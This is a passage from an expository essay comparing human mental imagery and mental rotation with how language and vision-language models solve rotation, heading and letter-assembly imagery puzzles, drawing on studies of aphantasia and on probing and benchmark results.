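In early layers $s$ is larger, and the similarity is close to 1. As the model computes its answer, $a$ grows, and the similarity falls through 0 towards −1. The two directions pass through every angle in between only because one signal gets stronger relative to the other. This would explain the result for lying equally well, because a lie also reverses the answer.

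A rotation in activation space would represent a turn only if its angle depended on the angle of the turn and later layers used the rotation. Researchers could test the first condition by seating other people at 45°, 90° and 135° from Alice and checking whether the activations rotate by corresponding amounts. There is little evidence on the second condition. In the lying task, copying the outputs of a few attention heads into honest runs changed the answers and produced some of the rotation. Yang, Chan and colleagues conclude only that the changed answers and the rotation probably have a common cause. They did not run this experiment on the task with Alice and Bob.

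### What could stand in for reaction time

A language model computes every token with the same number of layers, so researchers need a substitute for the response times that Shepard and Metzler measured. They could use the layer after which the model's answer stops changing, the number of tokens it writes before it answers, or its error rate at each angle of rotation.

If a model computes turns by an analog process, larger turns should take more layers. Suppose each layer can turn a representation by at most 15°. A 45° turn would take three layers and a 150° turn would take ten, so the layer at which the answer settles should rise linearly with the angle up to 180°. It should then fall, because turning right by 270° is the same as turning left by 90°. If the model runs out of layers, it should tend to give headings between the starting one and the correct one. There is no reason to expect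 any of these patterns from a model that looks up the result of each turn in a table.

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) shows that layers can stand in for time to some extent, though in a vision network and not a language model. It records the earliest of 24 layers at which the network reliably picks out the odd object in a set of pictures. Averaged over groups of trials, this layer correlated at 0.80 with people's response times, and each additional layer corresponded to about 31 milliseconds. But the correlation was only 0.16 after the researchers controlled for the network's confidence, so much of the match may reflect how hard the pictures were in general. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) uses similar measures for language models, such as the layer at which the model's confidence in the right answer rises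 most. Neither measure shows gradual rotation unless it increases with the angle of rotation itself.

One advantage of reasoning tokens is that a model can write more of them when a problem needs more steps. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that models wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer, even after controlling for problem length. But *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls token counts a coarse measure of computation and suggests looking at how many layers each token needs.

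Turning problems pose a further difficulty because written steps tend to follow the wording of the problem. A model can write "right by 270°, so now facing west" as briefly as it would for 90°. Comparing one turn of 180° with two turns of 90° would help. Gradual rotation should take about equally long in both cases because the total angle is the same, but a model that calculates one turn at a time should write more for two turns. The reasoning that Yang, Jian and colleagues recorded looks more like calculation.

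The existing data on angles are mostly error rates from models that take images as input. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) asked people and models whether two letters at different angles were the same or mirror images. People took longer as the angle increased but made only slightly more errors. The models' errors rose steeply, especially beyond 75°. Across angles up to 90°, the models' accuracy correlated at −0.88 with people's response times. Budny and colleagues conclude that the models lack the step-by-step visual processing that people use. When a model could use a tool to rotate the image, it got nearly every letter right.

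Their conclusion is almost the opposite of Shepard and Metzler's, although both studies found that larger angles were harder. Accuracy can fall with angle for several reasons other than analog rotation. For example, upside-down letters are presumably rare in the training data. A model can also ignore the angle altogether. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, showed models a person from above with a symbol such as a 6 on the floor, and asked what the person would see. GPT-4o-mini was right 82% of the time when the person's view differed from the model's by less than 45°, but only 7% of the time when it differed by more than 135°. Accuracy fell steadily in between, which would fit larger turns being harder, but 7% is so low that the model was probably naming the symbol as it appeared in the picture.

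Other models had more trouble in the middle of the range. In the same task, o4-mini was right 45% of the time at the smallest angles and 57% at the largest, but only about 30% in between. Prunty and colleagues think it relied on a shortcut for people facing the opposite way, such as turning a 6 into a 9. An analog process should instead do better at 90° than at 180°. In *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025), a version of Gemini did nearly as well as people when shapes differed by 90° but worse at other angles. This also looks more like familiarity with particular angles than a gradual turn.

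*A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes a network that gradually compares Shepard and Metzler's cube figures through a sequence of actions, much as people do when they can turn the figures themselves. The network partly explains how long people take to compare them. Nobody designed language models to work this way, so evidence that they do would have to come from their activations.

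The most direct test would use turns that are not multiples of 90°. If a model reads "turn right by 120 degrees", a probe for heading might find about 40° in one layer, 80° in a later one and 120° after that. Researchers could then hold the activation at 80° and see whether the model answers as if it had turned only 80°. Such results would show that the model passes through intermediate headings, and so far there is no good evidence that any language model does. They would not rule out a series of small updates to a stored fact about the angle, which is how Anderson's propositional model rotated a letter.

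## Imagery puzzles solved in words

Some psychologists now use language models as evidence about people. If a system that works with words can solve puzzles that people seem to solve by picturing things, perhaps people don't need pictures for them either.

### An umbrella made of two letters

In one imagery puzzle, people imagine a capital D, turn it 90° to the left so that it lies on its flat edge, and put a capital J underneath. Many report seeing an umbrella.

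Finke, Pinker and Farah introduced the puzzle in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (1989) to answer an argument against mental pictures. In 1985, Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg had asked people to memorise a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Those who saw one animal never found the other in their mental image, but could find it after drawing the figure from memory. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image has a fixed interpretation and is therefore more like a description than a picture.

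Finke and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which people discover something in an image that its description doesn't mention. In their last experiment, twelve students heard six sequences of three steps and tried to guess the final figure after each step. Nobody guessed the umbrella before hearing about the J. Judging by their later drawings, eleven of the twelve assembled the figure correctly, and ten of these named the umbrella. In an earlier experiment, students never named the right object on the 14 occasions when they had assembled the figure wrongly, so they were probably not guessing from the list of parts.

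The umbrella was unusually easy, though. Across all six figures, students who assembled a figure correctly recognised it only 48% of the time, and none recognised the clock face or the yield sign.

Finke and colleagues argued that knowing a figure is a J attached to a sideways D isn't enough to know that it depicts an umbrella. People have to work this out from the geometry, so their images must contain geometric information they can use to recognise objects. To make the point without appealing to pictures in the head, they described two machines that look at a checkerboard through a camera and check whether the pieces form an X. One machine then erases its record of the board, so only the other can check later whether the pieces also formed a tilted plus sign.

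This argument supports stored geometry but not necessarily a stored picture. The second machine stores a grid of light and dark points, but a list of coordinates would work as well. Pylyshyn thought the umbrella puzzle needed only an elementary inference from what umbrellas look like, which is easy to write out. A D has a straight line on the left and a curve on the right. A quarter turn to the left moves the right side to the top and the left side to the bottom, so the curve is now above the line. A J is a vertical stroke with a hook at its lower end. Putting the turned D on top of the J gives a dome above a hooked stem, which is what an umbrella looks like.

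Slezak (1991), in *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected*, objected that the students had never seen the figures. They heard descriptions, which already divide each figure into named parts. Slezak had people memorise drawings that look like one object when upright and a different one after a quarter turn. The second object is obvious to anyone who turns the page, but nobody found it by turning a mental image. So the umbrella puzzle may be poor evidence about images formed by looking at something. This kind of puzzle also suits a language model best, because it is posed in words.

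### Sixty puzzles for people and models

In *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, McCarty and Morales (2026) compared people with language models on 60 puzzles of this kind. Twelve came from Finke and colleagues, reworded for clarity, and 48 were new. In one new puzzle, two lowercase o's sit side by side, a third o rests on top of them, and a v touches them from below. The result could be balloons, a bunch of flowers or an ice cream. In another puzzle, an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D form a computer mouse.

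A hundred adults in the United States each listened to recordings of 15 puzzles and named what they had imagined, without drawing anything. Many puzzles had more than one reasonable answer, so 376 other people rated how well the answers described a picture of the intended figure, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These raters kept giving high marks to answers that only repeated the parts, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d, even after the researchers told them not to. McCarty and Morales therefore rated every answer themselves and averaged the two sets of ratings. One weakness is that half of each score comes from people who knew the intended answer, but the same answer got the same score whether a person or a model had given it.

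| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating images | 2.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, generating images | 2.04 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |
| GPT-4.1, generating images | 1.93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.91 |

The best models did significantly better than people, and did best when they wrote long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's o3 outperformed people when it worked only in words, but did worse when it had to generate a picture and modify it at each step. Models with openly released weights, such as DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b, were weaker. All these models date from 2025. Newer models would probably do better, but there seem to be no published scores for them on the same puzzles.

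Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results, since most of the puzzles were new and no model solved all twelve of the old ones. The models also did about as well when they got each puzzle in a separate conversation, so they hadn't just learned the method from earlier puzzles.

The comparison favours the models in one way, because a model can refer back to the instructions and everything it has written, whereas people have to keep the image in mind. On 18 occasions in one experiment by Finke and colleagues, students assembled a figure correctly but didn't name the intended object. On 15 of these, they named it after drawing the figure. People's scores may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to hold a whole image in mind. A fairer comparison would let people write notes but not draw.

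People and models also had trouble with different puzzles. The models' answers were more alike than people's, but individual answers from people often got higher ratings. Some mistakes came from misjudged proportions, which can turn a balloon with a string and a bow into a stick person. McCarty and Morales warn that people and machines can get similar scores even when they reach their answers in importantly different ways.

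### From a good score to a format

McCarty and Morales consider three hypotheses. The models could work out the figure purely from propositions, combine propositions with what training on images has taught them about how things look, or form something like a picture. The researchers favour a propositional explanation and suggest that people might be able to solve such puzzles in the same way.

The scores are good evidence that solving these puzzles doesn't require a human-like mental picture, since GPT-5 has no eyes or visual cortex and did better than the average person. But we can't tell from the scores alone which hypothesis is right because, as Anderson argued, behaviour cannot reveal the format of a representation.

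GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 to 2.04 with minimal reasoning, which is better evidence that words matter. Writing out the steps evidently helps, as it helped Qwen3-VL-32B keep track of its heading in a described room. But written reasoning and the activations that produce it can differ in format. Someone giving directions over the phone speaks only in sentences, even while looking at a map. A model that writes "the curve is now on top" may have applied a rule about quarter turns, or it may have read the position off a map-like arrangement of the strokes in its activations. Writing could help in both cases, because the model can build each step on a result it has already written down.

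The poor results with generated images don't rule out the third hypothesis either. If the image generator puts a stroke in the wrong place, the model has to continue from a faulty drawing. The resulting errors are weak evidence about what the model represents when it doesn't draw.

Nobody has probed these models on these puzzles, and outside researchers can't probe GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro because their weights aren't public. They could study gpt-oss-120b, at least on the puzzles it solves. They could look for a direction in its activations, after the instruction to turn the D, that represents whether the curve is on the top or bottom, then shift the activations from "top" to "bottom". If the model uses this information, it should stop answering "umbrella" and name something more like a cup on a hooked stem.

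That would still be compatible with a list of facts about the strokes. Researchers might learn more by repeatedly describing a circle on a line with a bow across it, making the circle a little larger each time. If a model has an analog representation of size, its activations should change gradually with the circle, and editing those activations directly should move its answer from a stick person towards a balloon. A model that only records "circle above line" would have no basis for choosing between the two.

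Training on images makes the results harder to interpret. The models that beat people can take images as input, so they have learned from pictures as well as text. Their success doesn't show that language alone is enough, even if they never formed a picture during the task. DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b work only with text and did worse, which fits the second hypothesis, but they differ from the best models in many other ways. To isolate the effect of images, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without. Even the text-only model might learn a lot about shapes from computer code that draws them.

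The puzzles are also easy to put into words. Most of the parts are letters or simple shapes, and most of the steps are quarter turns, reflections or additions above or below. *MentisOculi* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning with mental imagery, describes the task as purely linguistic. It recommends complex shapes, fine visual details and movements that don't fit a grid instead. One of its own tasks is to find which pieces cover a silhouette without gaps or overlaps. Doing this reliably in words would take a very long description, although a list of coordinates could replace the picture.

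### People who report no images

Some people also seem to solve imagery puzzles without mental pictures. *Aphantasia and hyperphantasia* (Zeman, 2024) reviews research on people at the two extremes of imagery vividness, those with few or no mental images (aphantasia) and those with an abundance of them (hyperphantasia). People with aphantasia sometimes have poorer memory of their own past and more difficulty recognizing faces.

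About 1–4% of people have aphantasia, according to *Aphantasia reimagined* (Phillips, 2025). Researchers usually identify it with a questionnaire that asks people to picture scenes, such as a rising sun, and rate how vivid each image is. Scores range from 16, for no image of any scene, to 80.

McCarty and Morales gave this questionnaire to their participants. The one person with a score of 16 came fifth out of 100 on the puzzles. Of the seven people who scored 75 or more, three came between 18th and 24th, and the other four came 77th or lower. Across all participants, the correlation between vividness and performance was −0.17, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.03, so vivid images are unlikely to help much on these puzzles.

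More controlled experiments have also found small differences or none. In a study by Pounder and colleagues that Phillips describes, people with aphantasia showed the same pattern of accuracy and response times as other people on mental rotation, though those with the lowest vividness scores were slower. Knight and colleagues tried to prevent people from using words. They showed a patch of tilted stripes for a quarter of a second, covered it with another pattern, and asked for the angle nine seconds later. In half the trials, people also had to memorise a sequence of dots during the delay. People with a vividness score of 16 did about as well as everyone else.

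One possible explanation is that people with aphantasia have no images and use other strategies, such as describing the problem to themselves. They would then be most like a model that reasons in words. This explanation is plausible for the letter puzzles but less so for the stripes, which people had very little time to describe.

Another explanation is that people with aphantasia have images without being aware of them. Phillips objects, in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, that such images should affect the body. Most people's pupils shrink slightly when they imagine something bright, and their skin shows signs of stress when they read a frightening story. People with aphantasia show neither effect. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because an unconscious image might be strong enough to guide a judgement and too weak to affect the pupils.

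Phillips proposes that many people with aphantasia can't imagine colour, brightness or the look of a surface, but can still imagine locations, directions and shapes, which people can also perceive by touch. The questionnaire would miss this spatial imagery because it asks how much an image is like normal vision. Some independent evidence supports the proposal. When people with aphantasia draw a scene from memory, they include fewer objects than others do, but they place them as accurately and get their sizes right.

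This seems the best of the three explanations, because it accounts for both the unresponsive pupils and the good performance. But the term "spatial imagery" describes what people represent without specifying the format. A person could store positions and angles in an array like Kosslyn's, or in a structural description like Hinton's, where labelled links carry continuous values. Aphantasia therefore weakens the case for detailed inner pictures without showing that people solve the puzzles in words. We can't conclude that the models solve them in words either. McCarty and Morales themselves suggest that a model trained mostly on text could extract the spatial relations among the strokes. If so, a representation of those relations is a likely alternative to both pictures and sentences.

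### Simulation without rendering

The Harvard Gazette's *Imagination* (2026) asks readers to imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks a ball off a table. Most people have some idea of where the person and the ball are, but many have not given the ball a colour. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman thinks imagination is more like a video game than a picture. A video game has separate programs for working out what happens and for drawing it.

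Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition*, argue that one part of the mind simulates how objects move and affect each other, while another renders how they look. On this view, aphantasia would impair only the rendering. People with aphantasia could still rotate an object mentally, because that would require its shape and orientation but not its colour or lighting.

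Luo, Gao and Deng (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, reject this division. They agree that people can simulate a scene without seeing it in their mind's eye, but think the simulation still needs finely detailed perceptual information. On their account, the brain represents how perceptual features relate to one another, and both spatial reasoning and conscious experience draw on that representation. People with aphantasia would have the representation and lack only the ability to turn it into conscious experience.

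Luo and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from the brain. Balaban and Ullman connect simulation with a visual pathway that guides action, and rendering with one that recognises objects. Luo and colleagues answer that the two pathways constantly exchange information, and that regions in the action pathway also carry information about what an object is. They add that in 12 cases of aphantasia caused by brain injury, the damage always affected areas connected to the left fusiform gyrus, a region involved in visual imagery. There was no significant damage to the prefrontal areas that they think monitor perceptual information.

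This is fairly weak evidence against a division. A brain region can carry detail that a task doesn't use, just as a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The injuries also fit Balaban and Ullman's account at least as well, since the fusiform gyrus belongs to the pathway they link to rendering. A stronger test would be whether people who have lost fine perceptual detail itself, not only the experience of it, can still mentally rotate shapes.

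Luo and colleagues expect AI systems to need the same kind of detail. They point out that models trained on images and text still struggle with mental rotation. Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, found the same difficulty in GPT-5.2, a newer model than the GPT-5 that did so well on letters. Given a picture of stacked cubes, it had to pick which of three other stacks was not a rotated version of the first. It was right 50% of the time, while people score about 79% and guessing would score 33%.

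Hayashi and Hirata then gave the model a tool that stored each stack in three dimensions, rotated it on command and returned a picture. Accuracy rose to 62.5% at most. The model used the tool to look at the stacks from various sides, but it never rotated one gradually until it matched another. When a reset command put matching stacks in the same orientation, accuracy rose to between 85% and 97.5%, so the model could compare the pictures once they were aligned.

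These results limit how far the success with letters generalises, but they only partly support Luo and colleagues. The tool stored and rotated the stacks for the model, so the remaining difficulty lay in reading the pictures and deciding how to turn the stacks. Researchers could separate perception from spatial reasoning by giving the model the same stacks as lists of cube coordinates. If it then did well, its difficulty with the pictures would be perceptual, and coordinates alone would be enough for the rotation.
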